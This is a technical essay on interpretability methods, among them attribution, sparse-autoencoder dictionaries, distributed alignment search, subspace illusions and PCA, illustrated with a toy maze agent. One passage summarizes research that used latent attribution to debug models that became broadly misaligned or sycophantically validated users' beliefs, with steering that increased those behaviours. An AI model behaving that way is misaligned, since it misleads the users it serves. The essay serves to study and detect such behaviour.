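| 1 | −0.111 | +0.330 |
| 2 | −0.113 | +0.338 |
| 4 | −0.128 | +0.351 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a single gradient already captures the dominant structure, but the piece of the missing part orthogonal to that gradient changed the cross-entropy by 0.330 despite having an attribution of exactly 0. The attribution is a reliable guide only for small changes and for the token's own prediction, whereas this piece was long and could also affect predictions at later tokens. The signs are stable, and the gradient does pick out an unusually effective direction. The missing part had an average cosine of only 0.010 with the gradient, so the piece along the gradient was roughly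 a hundredth as long as the orthogonal piece but had a third of its effect. Going from one gradient to four did not shrink the unexplained effect, which is unsurprising because 2,044 of the state's 2,048 dimensions were still left out.

### Dividing credit among overlapping atoms

A learned dictionary seems to offer a way out, since it proposes a definite list of directions. But if the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the state has dimensions, the same state can be written as a sum of atoms in many ways. Leave out the step counter and suppose the maze agent's dictionary has the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and b = (1, 1)/√2. The state (1, 1) is then the sum of these atoms multiplied by the codes

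(1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t)

for any number t. Multiplying each code by the output's slope along its atom gives the attributions

(1 − t, 0, t).

The two attributions always add up to 1. At t = 0 the readout direction receives all the credit, at t = 1 the encoding direction receives all of it, and at t = 0.5 each receives half. The agent is the same in all three cases, but training a sparse autoencoder fixes a value of t. A preference for few active atoms favours t = 1, which needs only one. The encoding direction then receives all the credit for an output that depends only on the first number.

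We could also ignore the codes and use A(u) for each atom separately. This removes the dependence on t, but the three atoms then score 1, 0 and 1, which adds up to 2 for an output of 1. The total is too high because the scores for overlapping atoms include the same displacement twice.

OpenAI researchers used this second option in December 2025 to search for the causes of unwanted behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically score a dictionary of two million atoms. For each atom u they compute

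−(∇L·u) × (u·(h − h̄)),

where L is the model's loss on a given completion (low when the completion is probable) and h̄ is the average state over many prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the state's position along u were set to its average. They sampled pairs of completions from the same prompts, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and ranked atoms by the difference between the two scores. Since they take the states from the prompt, which both completions share, this difference is itself a gradient attribution, for the gap between the two losses. Each pair still supplies one gradient at each token, and the ranking averages over tokens and pairs.

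The researchers studied two models. The first had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned, and the second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first and 148 for the second, then steered with each of the top 100 atoms and had GPT-5 grade the output. In both cases, more of these atoms changed the behaviour than atoms chosen for the largest difference in activity between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The same atom came first in both rankings. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, and produced provocative, aggressive text.

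The steering results add to the gradient evidence because they involve large changes and complete responses. They show that this atom can produce both behaviours. Dupre la Tour and Mossing go further, describing a single feature as causing both, but the ranking supports that claim less well. The ranking compares atoms only with one another, and with two million atoms in a space of far fewer dimensions, a direction between several of them might do just as well.

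Some methods divide a fixed total by an explicit convention. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a transformer's states into components chosen by the user and follows each component through the later layers. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score for the chosen token. Because a neuron's output depends on its whole input, the method needs a rule for sharing that output among the components. It uses a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If one component contributes 2 to the neuron's input and another contributes 0, the softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the output. A proportional rule would give them 100% and 0% of the same total.

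Such shares can still be useful. Hong and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat misleading information, which cut its accuracy on a set of factual prompts from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that their method ranked as most responsible raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method. Their method did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the shares help find harmful tokens, but a different sharing rule might have found them too.

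### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose the researcher measures the maze agent's probability of turning right, sigmoid(5z), instead of its action score. At z = 1 the probability is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.033. Because of this saturation, the attribution of a falls to 0.033, although moving from the baseline to the state raises the probability by 0.493. This nearly creates a new tie between a, which the agent reads, and the unread copy n, whose attribution is 0.

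Integrated gradients removes this tie because it uses the average slope between the baseline and the state, which is 0.493. Direction a therefore scores 0.493, while n still scores 0. But b also scores 0.493, and the direction halfway between a and b scores 0.60. The average gradient is still a single vector, so the tie between readout and encoding remains.

Transformers have many flat regions of this kind. Their attention layers move information between tokens, using a softmax to turn scores into a weight for each token. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores hardly affect any of the weights. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. *AtP* (2024) found that this saturation made gradient estimates miss many important components, especially the keys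 and queries from which a transformer computes these weights. It addresses this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using a linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared methods for ranking the attention heads and other large components of four language models, using 12 combinations of model and task. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the rest with their values from a contrasting run, and varied the number kept. One measure, CPR, is based on how much of the score gap between the correct and contrasting answers remains. It can exceed 1, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. The other, compactness, is based on how often the correct answer still scores higher, with more weight on small sets of components.

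| Method | Average CPR | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point times displacement | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| GIM, which softens the softmax when computing gradients | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Both ways of dealing with saturation improve greatly on the gradient at one point. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 brings no further improvement, so coarse averaging of the slopes does not explain the remaining gap in CPR. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking. At each training step it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. Arora and colleagues prove that its first step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. With learning switched off, it reached a CPR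 of only 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, so its advantage in CPR comes from the learning. It has almost no advantage in compactness.

Averaging the slopes did not help with smaller units. Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on eight tasks, and CPR averaged 1.49 for the gradient at one point, 1.47 for integrated gradients and 6.22 for Matryoshka Attribution. Heads and neurons are also components that the network's design already separates, so ranking them better does not determine which direction within a shared state carries a variable.

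### Attribution patching

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient by using the state h′ from another run as the point of comparison:

(∇z·u) × (u·(h′ − h)).

Taking the baseline h′ from another run can remove ties and false leads caused by a poor baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the maze direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, an equal mix of readout and step counter, scores 3 because the step count is large. If h′ comes from a run with the opposite cue and the same step count, this direction scores −1, while a scores −2. But b also scores −2, so attribution patching still does not distinguish the encoding direction from the readout direction.

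An obvious next move is to confirm the scores by actually doing the interchange. In the maze this adds nothing. For a linear output z = g·h, interchange along u adds (u·h′ − u·h)u to the state and so changes the output by

(g·u) × (u·(h′ − h)),

which is the attribution-patching formula. The two tests return the same number for every direction, and their agreement is not independent confirmation of any of them. In a nonlinear network, agreement does tell the researcher that the output is close to linear over the change in question, but two directions that tie in one test will then tie in the other.

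The gradient estimate matches real patching much better in some networks than in others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two on connections between components of a language model and found an R² of only 0.27. The gradient overestimated effects by about a factor of two. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. A good match in one network is therefore weak evidence that the estimate will be accurate in another.

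The estimate also depends on where the gradient is taken. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that gradients taken midway between the two states gave an estimate close to the effect of whole-state patching. On sets of runs that include each pair in both orders, gradients taken at the starting state had about twice the error, in the opposite direction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. These improvements bring the estimate closer to the effect of the intervention, so if two directions really have the same effect, the estimate will show the tie more clearly.

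### Impossibility theorems

Different networks can also tie by receiving the same attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on a rule from game theory for sharing gains.

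Integrated gradients can give an input the same score for two functions even when a small change in that input moves their outputs in opposite directions. For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But the gradient at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

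Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. When someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature, the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. In their experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on such questions. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

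The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so it does not imply that every attribution in a particular network is uninformative. It also exempts linear models, so it does not explain the tie between a and b. Arora and colleagues point out that it does not cover their method either, which is neither complete nor linear. This does not guarantee that their method is accurate.

When the gradient is unreliable, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. The equivalent for a hidden state is to change it along each candidate direction and run the rest of the network.

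## What patching, ablation and steering can separate

In the maze, interchange leaves the same tie as gradient attribution. Take a base run in which the cue was −1, with state (−1, −1, 5) at the junction, and a source run in which the cue was +1, with state (1, 1, 5). Let w be the gradient of the output, here (1, 0, 0), and let Δ be the source state minus the base state, here (2, 2, 0). To first order, interchange along a unit vector d changes the output by

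e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ),

the output's slope along d times the distance between the two runs along d. This is the attribution-patching formula, which is exact in the maze.

| Direction | Slope w·d | Distance d·Δ | Effect e(d) | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, the readout direction | 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, −1, 5) |
| b, the encoding direction | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2 | (1, 1, 5) |
| Halfway, 22.5 degrees from each | 0.92 | 2.61 | 2.41 | (1.41, 0, 5) |
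| Perpendicular to halfway | −0.38 | 1.08 | −0.41 | (−1.41, 0, 5) |

Replacing the whole state raises the score by 2, from −1 to 1, and so does interchange along either a or b. Interchange along the halfway direction replaces only part of the state but raises the score by 2.41, to 1.41, which is higher than any score the agent reaches in an ordinary run.

### The range of effects

If the perpendicular unit vectors d₁, d₂, … span the state space, Δ is the sum of the pieces (dᵢ·Δ)dᵢ. Taking the dot product with w gives

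w·Δ = e(d₁) + e(d₂) + …,

so the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole-state effect, just as attributions add up. One direction can exceed that total only if the others together move the output back. In the maze, 2.41 and −0.41 add up to 2.

The largest and smallest possible effects are the eigenvalues of a matrix. We can write e(d) as d·Md, where M = ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) is the symmetric part of wΔᵀ. Leaving out the step counter, which adds only zeros, wΔᵀ has the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), so M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues solve

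λ² − 2λ − 1 = 0,

which gives 1 ± √2, or 2.41 and −0.41. Unit vectors can produce every effect between these values and none outside them. The eigenvalues add up to 2, the whole-state effect. For any single pair of runs, the same calculation gives a range from ½(w·Δ − |w||Δ|) to ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), so some direction always exceeds the whole-state effect unless w and Δ point the same way.

Many directions share each effect inside the range. The vector (0.87, 0.29, 0.41) has a sizeable step-counter component, yet interchange along it also raises the score by 2. A researcher can rule it out by using source runs with other step counts, because its effect then varies with the count. Only a and b have an effect of 2 at every step count. More runs would therefore narrow the candidates to a and b but could not distinguish between them.

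### Letting training choose the direction

Researchers often let an optimiser choose the direction instead of testing a list. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher freezes the network's weights, starts from a random direction and performs the interchange on many pairs of runs. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction until the patched run gives the source run's answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable, even after the output has moved as far as whole-state patching would move it. In the maze, training would therefore move towards the halfway direction, which is neither the readout nor the encoding direction.

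In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the decomposition for averages over many pairs and for subspaces of any dimension. They also test its consequences for DAS on 90 tasks and fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They begin with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. The median ratio of the DAS effect to the whole-state effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models.

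Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, to the squared difference between the direction's effect on each pair and the effect of replacing that pair's whole input. Starting from the same directions, training now produced effects that differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%, so most of the excess had come from the training objective. The size of the excess was also predictable before training. On tasks with two possible answers, the readout direction and the mean change of the state were a median of 79.7 degrees apart. At that angle, the direction halfway between them has about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. Using each task's own angle, they predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

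The targeted loss removes the excess but does not break the tie. In the maze, a and b both hit the target on every pair, so training could return either, depending on where it starts. The same pattern appears in real networks. At positions throughout six smaller models, interchange along the difference of means, which estimates the encoding direction, produced 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect. Interchange along the average gradient produced 0.93 times that effect, and interchange along the direction halfway between the two produced 2.11 times. None of these directions came from training.

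Those measurements are part of a larger comparison of DAS and whole-state patching across 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence position. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with a second part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the effect of replacing the whole input.

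The table shows how much the comparison varies with position when Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". It gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of replacing the whole input. For the last column, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run.

| Position | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
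| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", almost all of the excess comes from making a later position attend more to this word. Across all positions, holding attention fixed removed 58% of DAS's summed excess but kept 90% of the summed whole-state effect. The first-order theory misses much of this. At 4,894 positions, at least one of three training runs exceeded the theory's predicted maximum.

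### A benchmark ranking and a reporting check

The excess matters when researchers rank methods by the size of their effects. CausalGym, a benchmark for locating linguistic information in language models, ranks methods this way on 29 tasks. Its published score for DAS is typically two to three times its score for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source sentence positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 entries, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Correcting the code brought linear probes and differences of means close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, but DAS still exceeded it on all 19 at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

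As a control, CausalGym subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels. After this correction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. The uncorrected ranking therefore favors DAS because DAS is trained to find the largest effect, and its lead is weak evidence that it locates information better. CausalGym had also traced a path through one model for words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and that path still appeared in the corrected results.

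Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things alongside any learned effect:

1. The effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval.
2. The ratio of the learned effect to it. A ratio above 1 is not, by itself, stronger evidence about that place.
3. Any place where the learned effect is positive but the whole-state effect is not. The learned effect is then no evidence that the network uses that place.

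They also recommend repeating the intervention with attention held fixed. The full check takes at most five patched runs per pair. It works best with a continuous score, such as the log odds of the two answers, because an excess can't show up in accuracy once whole-state patching gets every pair right.

### When a part legitimately exceeds the whole

An excess does not always indicate a problem. It can occur when whole-state patching also changes a second variable that has the opposite effect on the score. Suppose the maze agent's score were h₁ − 0.2s, and the source run had taken five more steps than the base run. Whole-state patching would add 2 for the cue and subtract 1 for the extra steps, for a net change of 1. Interchange along a would add the full 2 because it changes the cue without changing the step count.

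Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this in six subject–verb agreement tasks, where the original pairs changed the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"). With pairs that changed only the number, DAS's effect was still a median of 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs. A competing effect of the noun therefore does not explain the excess in these tasks, although something similar could in others.

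An effect larger than the whole-state effect shows that the output responds more to part of the change than to all of it. It doesn't show that the direction represents the variable more purely, or that the direction is wrong. An effect equal to the whole-state effect doesn't guarantee that the direction is right either, as a and b demonstrate.

### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave a more troubling example of such a match. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, so they call that direction causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is 0 in every ordinary run, but changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries x from the input to the output.

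Suppose the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 5. Interchange along h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, 2, 1), whose output is also 5, even though h₃, which normally carries x, is still 1. Along this direction, the difference between the runs comes entirely from h₁ and the output's slope comes entirely from h₂. The interchange combines them into a pathway that ordinary runs never use. It has exactly the same effect as interchanging the whole state, so the reporting check would not flag it.

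Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go shopping and John then hands something over. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers trained two directions for which name came first, one in the residual stream after layer 8 and one in the hidden units of that layer's MLP. Earlier research had found this MLP, which processes each token separately, unimportant for the task.

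They also split each trained direction into the part that directly affects the next stage of the computation and the part that does not. For the MLP, the next stage is the matrix that produces the block's output. For the residual stream, they used the three attention heads mainly responsible for the model's choice of name. The table shows how much each interchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

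| Part of the state replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that the next stage reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part of it that the next stage ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching the trained direction works even though patching the whole state does not. Removing the part of the direction that the next stage ignores eliminates most of its effect, which Makelov and colleagues interpret as an illusion. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the same test, and its cosine similarity with the gradient of the heads' attention is 0.78. They regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation, even though patching it also has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

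Even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, it was possible to find a direction with an even stronger effect. This is perhaps the best evidence for the paper's interpretation, because it shows that finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned. According to the paper, such directions are likely to exist in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. It recommends searching in the residual stream instead.

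### The reply

Several developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these effects are facts about distributed representations and that the word "illusion" is misleading. States naturally vary in ways that the next stage ignores, so a good direction may include some of that variation.

They support this by applying the splitting test to h₃ in the toy network. h₃ is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Interchange along the second part alone has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would classify h₃, the supposedly genuine direction, as an illusion.

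This result depends on the vector's length, 0.45. If we scale the readable part to length 1, it becomes the readout direction, and interchange along that direction always has the same effect as interchanging the whole state. The readable part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 is also a multiple of the readout direction, so after scaling both directions pass. Without scaling, the illusory direction retains 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Scaling removes the discrepancy for h₃ in this network, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. With or without scaling, the test cannot separate genuine from illusory directions when there is only one linear output. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the next matrix has 768 outputs.

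Both groups also observe that the toy network has no preferred axes. It computes its output as x − x + x in rotated coordinates, where the illusory direction carries the first x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. Their argument about GPT-2 assumes that MLPs and attention heads are real units of computation, so a rotation that mixes them would be a poor explanation. They also think it unlikely that nearly every MLP contains two strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

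The remaining disagreement is about the experiments. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that one component among several can matter without changing the answer by itself, and that three such components together would change it reliably. Both readings of the 46.7% are reasonable. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction need not represent anything general.

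### States outside the normal range

In the maze, interchange along a gives the state (1, −1, 5), in which the two copies of the cue disagree, as they never do in an ordinary run. Interchange along b gives the ordinary state (1, 1, 5). If the agent had a safeguard that stopped it whenever the copies disagreed, interchange along a would trigger it, and a researcher who recorded only the action score would not notice.

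Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often create unusual states. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can produce a point up to 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They prove a similar result for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured the shift for three common techniques: mean-difference patching, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. In each case, the altered states differed from ordinary states more than ordinary states differ from each other.

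Grant and colleagues call a change that produces an unusual state harmless if it has no effect on later computation, just as the maze agent's second number has no effect at the junction. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the test does not measure. The label depends on the claim being tested. The state (1, −1, 5) is harmless for a claim about the next action, but perhaps not for one about the rest of the run.

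Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling the two apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not alter ordinary behaviour. Switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

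In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways when these pushed individual units outside their normal range. Penalizing unusual downstream activity cut that share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to respond strongly, so these rates show that training will use such pathways when they are present, but not how common they are.

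On the pronoun task, an altered state's distance from the nearest ordinary state was worse than chance at detecting successes that depended on a planted pathway, because those states were often closer to ordinary ones than the states behind genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later units to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. But this method became unreliable in the larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

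They also applied the method to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement did, but only with a version of DAS that excluded the genuine direction. The mechanism that Makelov and colleagues described is real, and optimisation will use it when it is available. It is still unclear how common the mechanism is in ordinary models, particularly through pathways that keep every unit in range. These experiments can't settle whether to call it an illusion, which is a matter of interpretation.

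### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS restricts its candidates to directions or linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction. It allows any invertible function, called an alignment map, to turn the state into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between runs and converts the result back into a state. If the network then gives the answers that a proposed algorithm would give after the corresponding swap, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

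A sufficiently complicated map can provably make any algorithm for a task fit any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different states, and that every layer has states leading to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers. Under these assumptions, the map can work as a lookup table. Because each state identifies its input, the table can match it to the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and supply a state that produces that answer. The researcher then attributes the table's computation to the network.

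Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the two-name task, Sutter and colleagues used them to get near-perfect agreement between a proposed algorithm and Pythia models that still had random weights and could not do the task. With linear maps, by contrast, agreement rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned. The complicated maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, so testing on new material catches at least some of this overfitting.

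Restricting the map to a single direction avoids the theorem but does not make the answer unique. In the maze, one-dimensional linear candidates tie exactly, without any training. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network gave the right answer, the same kind of excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured.

### Steering, ablation and interchange compared

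Steering and ablation have first-order formulas much like the one for interchange. For a unit vector u and a state h, the changes in the output are:

- steering with strength α: α(w·u)
- ablation to a reference state r: −(w·u)(u·(h − r))
- interchange: (w·u)(u·Δ)

The next table shows the results of applying them to the base state (−1, −1, 5). For mean ablation, we take the average state to be (0, 0, 5).

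| Direction | Steering by 2u | Ablation to zero | Mean ablation | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, the readout direction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b, the encoding direction | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway between a and b | 1.85 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.41 |
| Equal mix of a and k | 1.41 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| n, the unread copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k, the step counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering at a fixed strength measures only the slope, so it cannot distinguish directions that make the same angle with the readout direction. It can separate a from b, but not b from an equal mix of a and the step counter. If the researcher may choose a different strength for each direction, steering cannot separate a from b either. This form of equivalence underlies the steering experiments discussed earlier.

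Ablation and interchange also depend on where the agent's states lie, which is enough to separate b from the mix. But they multiply the slope by how far the state is moved, so a large distance can make up for a low slope, which is why they give a and b the same score. Ablation also depends on its reference state, as attribution depends on its baseline. The mix has an effect of −2 with zero ablation and 0.5 with mean ablation. Even the mean is not an ordinary state, since it sets the cue to 0, a value the cue never takes.

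The subspace illusion can also affect ablation. Makelov and colleagues studied ROME, which changes one fact in a model by editing the weights of one MLP, in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate the edits by subtracting (v·h)v from the state, which is ablation when v has length 1. When they removed the part of v that the next matrix ignores, almost none of the effect remained. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the MLP stored the fact.

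Combining steering with an interchange distinguishes a from b. Steering measures the slope, and dividing the interchange effect by that slope gives the distance between the runs. Direction a has a slope of 1 and a distance of 2, while b has a slope of 0.71 and a distance of 2.83. These measurements do not establish which of the two properties makes a direction the memory. All three methods give zero for both n and k, and only the recorded states show that n contains the cue and k does not.

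Interventions can determine which numbers the agent uses. Suppose a second agent's score is the average of the two copies, (h₁ + h₂)/2. Its ordinary runs look exactly like the first agent's, but interchange along n raises its score by 1 and leaves the first agent's unchanged. We can therefore tell from a single intervention, but not from recorded states, whether the agent reads the second copy at the junction.

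Ablating a leaves the state (0, −1, 5), and ablating b leaves (0, 0, 5). Both give a score of 0 at the junction. But after a is ablated, the second number still holds a copy of the cue, and any later step that reads it could recover the memory. The scores do not show whether the agent will read that copy later.

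## What principal components and learned dictionaries each determine

The tests described so far need a candidate direction. Principal component analysis and learned dictionaries both supply candidates from recorded states alone, by finding the directions that optimise some quantity. Anyone who analyses the same states properly will find the same directions if only one set is optimal, but if several sets are, the choice depends on chance details of the sample or training.

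### When principal components are unique

PCA subtracts the average state and finds the unit vector u along which the recorded states vary most. The variance along u is u·Cu, where C is the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between each pair of numbers in the state. The first component is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

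In the maze, the cue has variance 1 and its two copies are always equal. If the step counter has variance v at the junction, C has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, v). Its eigenvectors are b with variance 2, k with variance v, and the difference between the copies, (1, −1, 0)/√2, with variance 0.

| Variance of the counter | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
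| 4 | k | b | (1, −1, 0)/√2 |
| 2 | any direction in the plane of b and k | the perpendicular direction in that plane | (1, −1, 0)/√2 |
| 1 | b | k | (1, −1, 0)/√2 |

The principal components are unique up to sign when their variances all differ, but if two variances are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane is equally good. The order of the components also depends on units. If the agent counted every second step instead of every step, the counter's variance would fall from about 4 to about 1 and b would move into first place, although the agent would behave the same.

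The readout direction a is not a principal component for any value of v, because multiplying it by C gives (1, 1, 0), which is not a multiple of a. With v = 4, the first component is the step counter, which does not affect the action. The zero-variance component has a slope of 0.71, as large as that of the encoding direction b, so a researcher who discards low-variance components would discard a direction that affects the action score as strongly as b does.

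Near-ties cause trouble too. If two variables have sample variances λ₁ and λ₂ and a chance covariance ε, the components rotate away from them by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂).

When two variables have variances of 2.1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.05, the principal components are rotated 22.5 degrees from the variables' axes. A sample of about 1,700 runs typically shows a covariance of that size by chance, even if the variables are independent. With variances of 4 and 2, the same covariance rotates the components by only 1.4 degrees.

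### Perpendicular components and false waves

PCA requires its components to be perpendicular, so it can return the wrong directions even when its answer is unique. Suppose a network carries two independent variables, each with variance 1, along unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The first component lies halfway between these vectors, with variance 1.5, and the second lies along their difference, with variance 0.5. Both components mix the two variables equally, and more data would only make the estimates of these mixtures more precise. In the maze, a and b are 45 degrees apart, so PCA cannot return both.

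PCA can also produce waves from a state that merely drifts. Suppose a hidden state has a great many numbers, each of which follows its own random walk during an episode. Nothing in the state repeats. Yet over an episode of T steps, the position along the jth component closely follows

cos(πjt/T),

and the component accounts for a share 6/(π²j²) of the variance. The first three therefore look like a half, one and one and a half cycles of a wave, and account for 61%, 15% and 7%. This happens because neighbouring states are similar, so smooth curves capture most of the variance, and each new curve has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which it achieves by changing direction more often. Some researchers call these waves phantom oscillations.

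Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, which could be mistaken for a path through some meaningful space. The ends of this parabola do not meet, unlike those of the closed loops that Li and colleagues found in their maze agents. Still, anyone who infers a rhythm from principal components should also run the same analysis on simulated drift of similar smoothness.

### Breaking the symmetry with outside information

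The axes can be free to rotate even when the variances differ. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) begins with a linear autoencoder, which compresses each state to a few numbers and rebuilds it from the same number of directions. If D holds the directions and Z the numbers, the reconstruction is DZ, and replacing D with DA and Z with A⁻¹Z leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Accurate reconstruction therefore determines the subspace but not the axes within it. Training can recover the principal components by keeping the directions perpendicular and repeatedly switching off all but the first few, with the number kept varying at random. The first direction then has to reconstruct the states as well as possible by itself, the first two as well as possible together, and so on.

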